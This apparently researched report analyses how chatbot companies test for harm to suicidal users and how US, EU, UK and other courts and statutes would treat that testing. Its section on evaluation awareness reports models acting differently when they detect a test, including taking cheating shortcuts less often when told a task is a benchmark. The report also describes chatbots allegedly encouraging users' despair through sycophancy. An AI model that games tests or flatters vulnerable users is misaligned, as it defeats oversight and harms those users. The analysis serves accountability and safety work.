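Live tests also raise an ethical problem. If a company already suspects that a new version is worse for suicidal users, an A/B test will give that version to some of them. The company should run simulations first and use live tests only to confirm that a version it believes is safe behaves as expected.

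### When a model recognises a test

A chatbot's test results may also be misleading if it behaves differently when it detects a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK government's AI Security Institute, December 2, 2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

Anthropic checks whether a model is treating a situation as a test by examining its internal activity during automated audits. Its method linked signs of this awareness to a concrete choice the model made in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) discusses the Mythos 5.2 results and objects that Anthropic published little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, so readers cannot tell how far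 to discount its safety results.

In at least one experiment, a model behaved better when its prompt described the task as a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it could cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line calling the environment a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

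Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the other direction. All six models they studied did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in similar real tasks. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for substantially raised or lowered its success rate, depending on whether the description was right or wrong.

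These experiments all involve agents carrying out tasks, so they don't show how a chatbot would treat a simulated Leo. A chatbot that recognised a suicide-prevention test might be more careful with him than with a real student. If it mistook the conversation for a test of role playing, it might go along with his despair. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats test awareness as a question of external validity, or whether a result holds outside the test.

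The best check is to compare test results with real use. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has begun tracking the gap between the two for agents. A chatbot company could do the same for emotional conversations by removing identifying details from a sample of real ones, grading them, and comparing their failure rate with the rate in similar simulated conversations.

OpenAI already has to explain a discrepancy of this kind between GPT-5.3 Instant's lower scores on self-harm tests and its live measurements. The tests may have exaggerated a problem real users seldom encounter, or the live sample may have been too small to show it.

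## How would a court weigh a company's testing as evidence of reasonable care?

The plaintiffs in the coordinated San Francisco cases allege that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without adequately testing how its sycophantic design would affect users' mental health, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). A jury deciding whether that was a breach would have to ask what testing a reasonable company would have done. No court has reported a ruling on a chatbot company's tests of long conversations, so the best guides are older cases about barges, tugs and cars.

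### The Hand formula

Judge Learned Hand set out his formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a Second Circuit case about a sunken barge. In January 1944, two men from a tug adjusted the lines holding a row of barges to a Manhattan pier, and the row soon broke loose. One barge, the Anna C, drifted against a tanker. The tanker's propeller made a hole in the barge, which sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak. The bargee, who was supposed to look after the barge, had gone ashore 21 hours before it broke loose.

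Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless too. Under his formula, the owner was careless if the burden of keeping someone on board ($B$) was less than the probability of harm ($P$) multiplied by the loss ($L$). A storm or a crowded harbour makes an accident more likely, but never letting the bargee go ashore would be a heavy burden. Since other vessels were constantly moving barges in and out of this wartime harbour, Hand held that the owner should have had someone on board during daylight working hours.

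Judge Hand blamed the owner only for harm that a bargee could have prevented. The men from the tug would have ignored a bargee's protests about the lines, so his absence did not cause the collision. But he could have called for help before the barge sank. In a chatbot case, $P$ should therefore cover only the harm that better testing would have prevented, not every death among the company's users.

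### An invented decision about a release

Suppose that a company with 100 million users is about to release a new model. Testing it in long conversations, fixing the faults and delaying the launch would cost $20 million. This would prevent four deaths in the first year, and each death counts as a loss of $10 million. (All of these numbers are invented.) For each user, the calculation is

$$P \times L = \frac{4}{100{,}000{,}000} \times \$10{,}000{,}000 = \$0.40$$

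The burden is $0.20 per user, so the company should run the tests. It would break even if the tests prevented two deaths, or one for every 50 million users. No study could measure a risk that small directly, so the company would have to work with a range of estimates.

| What the tests might find | Chance | Deaths prevented | Contribution to the expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing important | 60% | 0 | $0 |
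| A moderate fault | 30% | 4 | $12 million |
| A severe fault | 10% | 30 | $30 million |

The expected benefit is $42 million, about twice the cost, even though the tests will probably find nothing important. But if the chance of a severe fault were 1 percent instead of 10, the expected benefit would be $15 million, less than the cost, and the company could reasonably skip the tests. Nobody knows the real chance, and because the family has to prove breach, the company benefits if the experts can only guess.

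A smaller test can reduce that uncertainty. If a few hundred long conversations cost $200,000, they would be worth running if they had more than a 1-in-50 chance of preventing one death. Uncertainty is therefore a poor excuse for not testing long conversations at all, though it might excuse a company that ran 300 instead of 30,000.

At $0.40 per user, a small developer whose app has 50,000 users could justify spending only $20,000 on testing. But lonely people may be more likely to choose a companion app than a general-purpose chatbot. If this were a companion app and its users were 100 times as likely to suffer harm that testing could prevent, the developer could justify spending $2 million.

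Jurors rarely do this arithmetic. Under California's standard instruction, they decide what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation, with no mention of the formula. Lawyers and expert witnesses can still use the same reasoning to argue that a precaution would have cost little compared with the harm it would have prevented.

### What if no other company ran such tests?

A chatbot company may argue that it tested its model as thoroughly as its rivals test theirs. Hand considered a similar argument in a 1932 case, which Whitney excerpts at length in *The T.J. Hooper*. Two tugs, the Hooper and the Montrose, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. A radio forecast had predicted strengthening winds, but the tugs' radios were not working. The radios belonged to the crew, and the tugs' owner neither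 supplied nor checked them.

Only one company in the trade supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner had done as much as most of its competitors. Hand still held the tugs liable. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. An adequate radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and it offered great protection.

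Under this reasoning, evidence that other developers relied on single prompts when OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 would help OpenAI but wouldn't settle the case. Jurors would also have to consider whether tests with simulated users were affordable and reliable enough at the time. The argument that they weren't gets weaker each year. OpenAI was using simulated users by March 2026, so a rival that releases a companion chatbot today after testing it only with single prompts is in much the same position as the owner of the tugs.

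Custom can carry more weight. In Carroll Towing, Hand left open whether the harbour's custom should decide if a bargee had to stay on board at night. Courts also usually judge doctors by the accepted practice of their profession. But AI developers have no licensing body or settled professional standard for testing emotional conversations, so a court has little reason to defer to their practices in the same way.

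Voluntary frameworks could help a court judge whether a company's testing was reasonable. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It advises developers to test AI systems before deployment and regularly during use. A July 2024 supplement on generative AI includes "emotional entanglement" with AI systems among the risks it describes.

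A company that followed NIST's advice could offer that as evidence of care. A family could use the supplement to show that the risk was public knowledge before Adam Raine began using ChatGPT that September. But the framework is voluntary, so departing from it does not prove negligence. It also doesn't set a minimum number of conversation turns or a passing score for tests involving suicide, so a company could follow it faithfully and still test too little.

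### When a company ignores a bad result

Good test results support a company's claim that it took reasonable care if the tests covered the danger that injured the plaintiff. A plaintiff can also use bad results against the company, as in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (California Court of Appeal, 1981).

Ford crash-tested its new small car, the Pinto, and found that a rear impact at 21 miles per hour could puncture the fuel tank. Modified versions passed similar tests. According to the court, changes costing $15.30 per car would have made the tank safe when a larger Ford, the Galaxie, hit the Pinto from behind at 34 to 38 miles per hour. Ford sold the car without these changes. In 1972, a Galaxie travelling at 28 to 37 miles per hour hit Lilly Gray's stalled Pinto, which caught fire. Gray died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe burns.

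The test results had reached the executives who approved production. Harley Copp, who had been in charge of the crash tests, testified that management knew about the danger and went ahead to save money. The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the Court of Appeal upheld that amount, finding substantial evidence of "conscious disregard" for the probability of injury.

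A failed test did not by itself make Ford's conduct malicious. Engineers in the industry were expected to redesign and retest a prototype that failed, so industry custom counted against Ford. A chatbot company that finds a dangerous fault, fixes it and retests has a record of care, even though the first result looks terrible on its own.

The court criticised Ford for "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits", yet Hand's formula requires a company to compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. A careful company therefore has to make that comparison, and a plaintiff's lawyer may later read it to a jury. The company will find it much easier to defend a memo comparing the risk to suicidal users with the comfort other users get from the chatbot than one comparing deaths with subscription revenue.

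GPT-4o's score of 73.5 percent in multi-turn self-harm tests is weaker evidence than Ford's crash tests. Ford had reproduced almost the same accident that later injured Grimshaw, while the score doesn't show how many real users would be harmed. If OpenAI's executives had seen the score before Adam Raine's death and rejected an inexpensive fix, his parents could make an argument much like Grimshaw's, but it is still unclear when the company obtained the result.

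California has made punitive damages harder to win since Grimshaw's trial. Plaintiffs must now prove they are warranted by clear and convincing evidence, a standard Grimshaw did not have to meet. Under Public.Law's copy of *Civil Code section 3294*, a plaintiff who relies on malice but cannot prove intent to injure must prove "despicable conduct" with a willful and conscious disregard for others' safety. The state's standard jury instruction describes despicable conduct as so vile or contemptible that reasonable people would despise it.

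A plaintiff would also have to show that senior management was involved, and *Court of Appeal vacates punitive damages* (Horvitz & Levy, 2018) describes the test for who counts as a "managing agent" as fairly demanding. A junior researcher's alarmed email would therefore count for much less than the minutes of a meeting at which an executive discussed the email.

California also bars punitive damages in wrongful death claims. Gray's heirs could not seek them, and the Court of Appeal upheld the bar in another Pinto case that year, summarised in LexPlug's *Ford Motor Co. v. Superior Court*. The parents of a user who died would normally have to seek punitive damages through the estate's survival claim instead.

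### Does this discourage companies from testing?

Some lawyers might conclude that a company is safer if it never tests long conversations. A plaintiff would then have no failed test to find, whereas a company that tests and ignores a bad result risks punitive damages.

A company can be liable for an untested risk that it should have known about. If a few hundred simulated conversations would have revealed the fault, a jury can find the company negligent for not running them. Ignorance would then protect it only from punitive damages. A company that avoided testing because it expected a bad result could face punitive damages too, especially if someone had put the reason in writing.

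Testing also protects a company by preventing injuries. The Supreme Court of California reasoned similarly about repairs in *Ault v. International Harvester*, a 1974 case about a vehicle's gear box. The court thought a mass producer would not realistically leave a product unimproved, and risk countless more lawsuits, just because the improvement could be used as evidence against it. The court cited no data on how companies behave, but its argument seems even stronger for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

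A more realistic worry is that companies will keep testing but write less down, or have their lawyers commission the tests to try to keep them confidential. Attorney-client privilege generally protects communications with a lawyer, not the underlying facts, and California courts have refused to create a separate privilege for a company's self-criticism. Such records can also become public, as the ruling on the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations shows. A company might have a better argument for sealing test methods that are trade secrets, but it should not count on its tests staying confidential.

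### Monitoring and warnings after release

A reasonable company also monitors its chatbot after release, because simulated users can't represent every real user. OpenAI's faulty update in April 2025 passed its tests, but users exposed the problem within two days.

Complaints from other users can be evidence in a later case. In *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974), the Supreme Court of California allowed experts to describe two other accidents involving gear boxes made of the same aluminium alloy. Other accidents can help prove a defect, its role in causing the injury or the maker's knowledge, as long as the circumstances were similar and the events were not too far apart in time. After a user's death, the family could therefore use earlier complaints that the same model had encouraged users to withdraw from relatives. The company would answer that those users had a different version,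 different memory settings or a different kind of conversation. Complaints that arrived after the death might still help prove a defect, but not what the company knew beforehand.

The company may also have a duty to warn people after it has supplied the product. Under the Restatement (Third), this depends on whether the company knew or should have known of a substantial risk, whether it could identify the people in danger and assume they were unaware of the risk, whether a warning could reach them and be useful, and whether the risk justified the effort of warning them.

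A chatbot company can message every account, whereas a carmaker may struggle to find the third owner of an old car. The chatbot company also runs the model on its own computers, so it can repair the product without anyone bringing it in. A prompt repair would be better evidence of reasonable care than a warning if the user is already too absorbed to heed one.

### Can a jury hear about later safety fixes?

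A family suing over a death that occurred before October 2025 would want jurors to hear how much OpenAI's update that month improved its mental health scores, because the improvement suggests a safer model had been achievable. Whether jurors hear it depends on the court and the type of claim.

Courts have traditionally excluded evidence of later repairs when plaintiffs offer it to prove carelessness. Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code excludes evidence of later precautions when it is offered to prove negligence or "culpable conduct". Advocate's *Admitting subsequent repairs into evidence* explains that the rule exists because the state does not want to discourage owners from making their property safer.

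In *Ault*, the Supreme Court of California held that this rule does not cover strict liability. Darrell Ault was riding in a vehicle that plunged into a canyon, and experts blamed metal fatigue in its aluminium gear box. Three years after the accident, the manufacturer switched to malleable iron. The court let the jury hear about the change because strict liability does not require proof of culpable conduct.

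Justice Clark dissented. He pointed out that carmakers make hundreds of changes to each new model, many to cut costs or attract buyers, and he feared jurors would mistake an ordinary improvement for an admission of fault. His objection applies well to chatbots, since developers release new models every few months for reasons that have little to do with safety.

Federal courts follow a stricter rule. Under the text in Counsel Stack's *Rule 407*, a plaintiff cannot use a measure taken after an injury to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. A 1997 amendment extended the rule to strict liability, according to *Strict Liability Cases*. Florida Justice notes that Florida's section 90.407 is broadly similar, though its exceptions have developed separately.

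| Court | To prove negligence | To prove a defect in strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Federal | Excluded | Excluded |
| California state | Excluded | Admissible under *Ault* |
| Florida state | Excluded | Excluded |

In the two lawsuits over Stein-Erik Soelberg's conversations, his mother's estate is suing in a California state court, so it could use the October update to help prove that GPT-4o was defective. His own estate is suing in federal court and probably could not. But if the San Francisco judge decides that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, his mother's estate will lose its strict liability claim and will no longer be able to use the update this way.

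The federal rule has exceptions. If OpenAI disputes that a safer model was feasible, the judge may let the plaintiff use the update to prove that it was. The judge may also admit the update to contradict a witness, such as one who testifies that nobody could have improved the model's replies. A careful defendant will therefore concede that improvement was possible and dispute whether reasonable care required it sooner.

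The exclusion does not cover measures taken before the event that injured the plaintiff, according to a note by the North Dakota Courts on the 1997 amendment. On that reading, a plaintiff injured in 2026 could use OpenAI's 2025 improvements even to prove negligence. The improvements might also help OpenAI by showing that it was working on the problem.

Lawyers can also dispute what counts as a remedial measure. McQuillan (2023), in *Limiting Limited Liability*, points out that Rule 407 never defines the term, so courts reach different results. Many federal courts exclude evidence of a repair but admit evidence of the investigation that led to it. Under that approach, jurors could read OpenAI's published account of what its tests had missed in April 2025, even if they could not hear that it had withdrawn the update.

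### From a weak testing record to a strong one

The following scale is analysis, not law, since no court has yet ruled on such a record. It concerns negligence, not strict liability.

| What the company did | Documents it would need | Probable value as evidence of care |
|---|---|---|
| Tested only single prompts | Prompts, scores and the reasons for leaving out longer conversations | Weak if long emotional use was foreseeable |
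| Had staff or experts chat with the model informally | Testers' notes and qualifications, and a record of who read their concerns | Limited; unanswered concerns may help the plaintiff |
| Ran multi-turn tests without a pass mark | User profiles, full transcripts, scoring rules and the grader's error rate | Moderate, if the results were good |
| Set a pass mark, fixed failures and tested again | A pass mark dated before the results, a log of changes, the new results and an executive's signed decision | Strong |
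| Did all of this, had outsiders check it and monitored real use | The outside report, complaint records, live failure rates and decisions to delay or withdraw a model | Strongest, especially if a bad result had ever stopped a release |

Sophisticated testing can hurt a company's defense. If executives released a model unchanged after multi-turn tests showed that it encouraged suicidal users, the quality of those tests would make it easier to prove that the executives knew of the risk.

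On this scale, OpenAI's published record has improved since April 2025, when it relied heavily on informal chats to judge a model's personality. But its decision to release GPT-5.3 Instant despite lower scores on self-harm tests is hard for outsiders to assess. Internal documents could make it look better or worse, depending on whether the company had set a minimum score and how many live conversations it had checked.

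National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that plaintiffs will seek safety evaluations, records of adversarial testing and messages about product plans. It describes documented, repeated testing as a material advantage for a defendant. In a Mondaq article written for the defence side, Arnold & Porter advises companies to record why they made each safety decision. The firm warns that internal documents without enough context often do more to support a claim for punitive damages than the design decisions themselves.

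The record should also include transcripts of real conversations. Yao includes "forensic logging" in a proposed standard of care for AI agents, so that a court can reconstruct how an interaction went wrong. For a chatbot, the log should also identify the model version, the standing instructions and the memories the software supplied. Without these details, an expert could not reliably repeat the conversation.

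In the invented case of Leo, a student, the company's internal test on day 41 showed that replies to despair got worse after weeks of conversation. Leo stated his intention on day 58, so the company had 17 days to act. It would have a strong record if it could show that someone with authority saw the result promptly, that engineers limited memory or moved long-term users to a safer model, and that they tested the change before day 58. If the fix was unfinished by then, dated evidence of serious work on it would still help the company. If the company's file contained only the failed test, that test would be among the best evidence for Leo's parents.

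## What do statutes and other countries' laws add?

A jury deciding whether a company tested its chatbot carefully enough usually has only a general standard to apply, but a statute can supply a specific one. If the law requires a chatbot to refer suicidal users to a crisis line and the chatbot doesn't, a family suing the company doesn't have to persuade the jury that a careful company would have made the referral.

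### When breaking a statute counts as negligence

Under a doctrine called negligence per se, a plaintiff can use the defendant's violation of a statute to establish negligence. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes negligence if the violation caused the injury and the legislature meant the statute to prevent that kind of injury and to protect a group that includes the victim. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have done. Florida's courts apply a similar rule to statutes that protect a particular group from a particular kind of injury, but treat most other violations only as evidence of negligence.

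Leo, the invented student, was 19, so his parents could not base a negligence per se claim on a law that protects only children. Even if a law covered him, they would have to prove that obeying it would have saved him.

Some of the coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI already include this kind of claim, but those claims rely on a crime that requires intent. California's new chatbot statutes do not require intent, but they are less useful to these plaintiffs because most of the deaths happened before the statutes took effect.

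Obeying a statute is usually evidence of reasonable care but not a complete defence, because the law may set only a minimum. *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993) was an exception. A mother who could read only Spanish gave her baby aspirin with an English warning about Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness. The Supreme Court of California held that the manufacturer did not have to add a Spanish warning, since lawmakers and regulators had considered the question of language and required only English. A chatbot company could make a similar argument if a statute specified exactly how often it must remind users to take a break. But California's two chatbot statutes expressly preserve a company's other legal duties, so it would be hard to argue that the legislature considered compliance enough.

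### California's SB 243

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), known as SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires the operator of a companion chatbot to:

- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service;
- tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled;
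- remind users it knows are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are talking to a machine;
- take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit images and suggestions from those minors;
- report each year, from July 2027, how many crisis referrals it made and what protocols it has for suicidal users.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The statute does not specify how to count violations. If each unanswered message about suicide is a separate violation, 300 messages would mean $300,000 in damages, compared with $1,000 if the missing protocol is a single violation. The difference would matter most to a user who survived and had few measurable losses.

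SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as one that gives humanlike responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. The definition depends on what the product can do, not on how the company advertises it. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, think it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots, and the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims warns that it may reach products not designed purely for social use. The statute excludes bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance. ChatGPT would be hard to fit within that exclusion, because people also use it as a confidant and its memory carries over between chats. There is no reported ruling on the question.

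SB 243 would help a plaintiff most once the user had mentioned suicide. On day 41, Leo wrote only that nobody would notice if he disappeared, and a company could argue that this did not trigger the duty to refer him to a crisis line. On day 58, he said he did not expect to be alive the following week, so the company would probably have broken the law if its chatbot failed to give him a crisis line. If the chatbot did give him one, the company would have met that requirement even if the previous two months of conversation had isolated him. The crisis protocol also does not cover delusions, so it would do little for someone suing over a breakdown without suicidal thoughts.

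The annual reports may be more useful to later plaintiffs, because a company that has to count its crisis referrals cannot plausibly claim it had no idea how many of its users talked about suicide.

Mathias Habib died in April 2026, after SB 243 had taken effect, but his family is from Lebanon. The statute defines an operator as someone who offers the chatbot to "a user in the state". OpenAI meets that definition, but it could argue that the legislature did not mean to protect users overseas.

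### Adam's Law

California's second chatbot statute, SB 1119, is named after Adam Raine. It applies to users under 18 and deals much more directly with how a conversation develops. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), companies that admit children will have to follow most of its rules from July 1, 2027. By default, children will be limited to chatting for one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent will be able to change these limits. Adam allegedly spent much longer than that on ChatGPT.

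Memory between chats will also be off by default. For users aged 16 or 17, a company can turn it on only with effective guardrails against "degradation" of its safety measures, such as controls that stop memory from reinforcing earlier talk of dangerous subjects, or limits on multi-turn conversations. The legislature has therefore recognized in law the problem that OpenAI described in August 2025, and a company would struggle to convince a jury in 2028 that the problem was unforeseeable.

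Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to have feelings, flattering the child excessively, encouraging emotional reliance or discouraging breaks. Families now challenge similar features as design defects. A child's family would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable measures to prevent such replies and that this failure caused actual harm, but not that any one reply was dangerous by itself. For emotional harm, the distress must be serious.

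Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, a company must assess and document the "reasonably foreseeable" risks to children and take reasonable measures to reduce them. If it relies only on public benchmarks, it must explain why it ran no other tests. Public prosecutors can sue under the statute over a missing assessment, but families cannot. A completed assessment could still become important evidence in a negligence case, because a company that had listed emotional dependence as a foreseeable risk would struggle to deny later that it was foreseeable.

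Larger companies must have an independent audit by 2029. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, and these probably include the makers of many small companion apps.

The statute also requires a company to keep, for at least three years, records of conversations that indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it. This requirement applies if the company has notified a parent or knows that the child died or was seriously hurt because of the conversations. Keeping these records would make it easier for parents to obtain the whole transcript.

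Under California's chatbot law, when a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, a company can either notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. A company that chose the crisis line would have complied with this rule even if the parents learned nothing until later. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reports that OpenAI supported the law, but describes a stricter rule under which companies will have to alert parents when they detect a threat of self-harm.

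Adam's Law repeals SB 243's special rules for minors on January 1, 2027, six months before most of the replacements take effect. As written, the law will let the three-hour reminder lapse during that gap, although the crisis protocol for users of all ages will remain.

For adults such as Leo and Zane Shamblin, Adam's Law could at most serve as evidence. If companies can limit memory and flattery for a 17-year-old, the family of a 19-year-old can argue that the same design was feasible for adults. The company would answer that adults are entitled to choose a more affectionate product.

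### AB 316 and the autonomous machine

AB 316 took effect on the same day as SB 243 and applies to AI of every kind. It added California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

Under AB 316, OpenAI could not escape liability by arguing that ChatGPT chose its own words. But the statute does not make anything easier for the plaintiff to prove, and it still lets a defendant present evidence about causation and foreseeability. OpenAI could therefore argue that no reasonable developer would have expected the model to behave that way, or that the user would have died anyway. In cases over deaths in 2025, it might also argue that the statute does not apply to what it did before 2026.

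### New York and the other states

New York's first law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires regular reminders that the companion is not human and a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts, whatever the user's age. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law on October 28, 2026, which bans a dozen kinds of "unsafe" feature for users under 18 from January 1. *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse) lists pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm among them. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general can sue for damages and ask a court to shut a chatbot down. The state can therefore act before anyone dies. A family suing in tort could still try to use a violation as proof of negligence.

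State legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). By September, twelve states had companion chatbot laws, and *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares them. All twelve require crisis protocols and disclosure that the chatbot is an AI. The following provisions take effect in 2027 and go further in ways that would matter in a long conversation.

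| State | Provision | Possible effect on a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Georgia, Oregon | The crisis protocol must escalate when a user shows repeated or severe signs of crisis | Showing the same crisis line for the hundredth time may not be enough |
| Oregon | Clinical best practices must guide further help for a user who remains suicidal after a referral | Clinicians could testify about what the chatbot should have done next |
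| Connecticut | No companion chatbot for minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that it can engage in certain harmful interactions | Foreseeability would depend on what the product can do, not on what one child typed |
| Washington | The chatbot must not claim to be human to any user | Adults could rely on it as well as children |
| Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | The law covers bots that simulate human conversation, with some exceptions | A general assistant would find it harder to argue that it is not a companion |

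The escalation rules best fit a case like Adam Raine's, in which OpenAI relies on ChatGPT's repeated referrals, because under these rules a user's continued despair after a referral is a reason to do something else. Florida was not among the twelve states, so families there will depend mainly on ordinary tort law.

### Bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on liability for chatbot conversations. The most direct proposal is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. As introduced, it would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court over defective design or a failure to warn. It would also stop developers from using their terms of service to limit this liability, and would let states give users stronger protection. The biggest change for the families suing OpenAI is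 that the bill would end the argument that ChatGPT is a service, though they would still have to prove a defect and causation.

In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Depending on its final wording, the Act might help people such as Suzanne Adams's family, who never used the chatbot that allegedly contributed to their loss.

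The House and Senate also disagree about children's safety. The package the House approved on June 29 omits the Senate's requirement that technology companies "exercise reasonable care" to prevent harm to minors, according to *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (Birnbaum, 2026). In August, a Senate committee unanimously advanced its own bills, which would make AI companies offer family accounts through which parents could manage a child's chatbot use. Some senators have called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

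Other proposals would override state laws. A bipartisan House draft from June would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In September, Senate negotiators discussed a wider plan that combined a federal duty of care with an override of state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) explains that the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. Families could lose state protections under such a plan, while a federal duty aimed at catastrophes would do little for one suicidal user.

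Whether an override would also block tort claims could depend on its exact wording. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a federal ban on additional state "requirements" for certain medical devices also barred injury lawsuits. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), it held that a federal ban on state boat-safety laws and regulations did not bar them. The House draft refers to laws "targeting" model development, which seems more likely to block the risk assessments in Adam's Law than negligence claims, because negligence law applies to everyone.

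The White House has also opposed a Utah bill on AI transparency and child safety, calling it "unfixable", according to Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does*. While Congress remains divided, judges may set the first national standards.

### Product liability in the European Union and India

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet, and imposes liability without proof of carelessness. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Leo began using his chatbot in the spring of 2026, so his case in Europe would fall under the older rules, which left it uncertain whether software was a product. A company that substantially modifies an older model after that date may bring it under the new rules.

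Member states had to put the directive into national law by the same date. It is unconfirmed which of the 27 had done so by early December. Until a state has done so, an individual generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company there.

Compensation is available for death, physical injury and medically recognised damage to psychological health. A user treated for psychosis could therefore sue without having been physically hurt, but loneliness or distress without a recognised condition would not be enough.

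The directive's rules on evidence would help a family most. A claimant who shows that the claim is plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. American plaintiffs already have discovery, but in many European countries a family might otherwise never see a company's tests of long conversations.

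A court must also presume a defect, causation or both if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or causal link is at least likely. The presumption would add little in an American court, where a plaintiff only has to show that causation is more likely than not. It could change the result in countries such as Germany, where judges normally require much greater certainty. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

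Companies would still have defences. One is that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under the company's control, although member states can limit this defence. OpenAI warned about long conversations in 2025, so it could hardly use this defence for that problem in a model released in 2027.

EU law raises a dispute similar to the American one about design and ideas. The directive's introductory text states that information is not a product. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that printing bad health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A reader had followed the advice and left grated horseradish on her skin for hours. A chatbot company could cite *Krone* if the family blamed one piece of advice. The case would be less persuasive against a claim that memory and sycophancy made the software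 unsafe over several months.

India's Consumer Protection Act is narrower than the EU directive. Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI and Consumer Rights in India* that the Act could cover a chatbot that encouraged self-harm. But it compensates emotional distress only when the distress accompanies physical injury, illness or property damage. It also excludes free services, which may leave out people who use a chatbot without paying, whereas the EU directive covers commercial products even when they are free.

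### Negligence in the United Kingdom and Canada

Britain's strict product liability law dates from 1987 and does not clearly cover software that people use online, so a family in the United Kingdom would probably sue in negligence. Courts there, like American ones, distinguish between creating a danger and failing to rescue someone from it. A claimant whose injury is purely mental must have a recognised psychiatric illness. Parents who developed one after their child's death would face a further barrier, because courts usually compensate relatives only if they witnessed an accident or its immediate aftermath.

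British law is more favourable to families on suicide. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), a factory machine badly injured Thomas Corr, who became severely depressed and killed himself almost six years later. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held his employer liable for the death, even though he had understood what he was doing. Under California's older approach in *Tate v. Canonica*, his widow might have had to prove that he acted on an uncontrollable impulse. But Corr's employer had already injured him, whereas a chatbot user's family would first have to show that the conversations caused or worsened the user's depression.

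Canadian judges deciding whether to recognise a new duty of care ask whether the harm was foreseeable and the relationship between the parties close enough, then consider wider policy. The victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting would have to meet that test if the American court sent their cases to Canada. Mental injury is easier to prove in Canada than in the United Kingdom because, since *Saadati v. Moorhead* (2017), a claimant has needed only evidence of a serious and prolonged disturbance, not a diagnosis.

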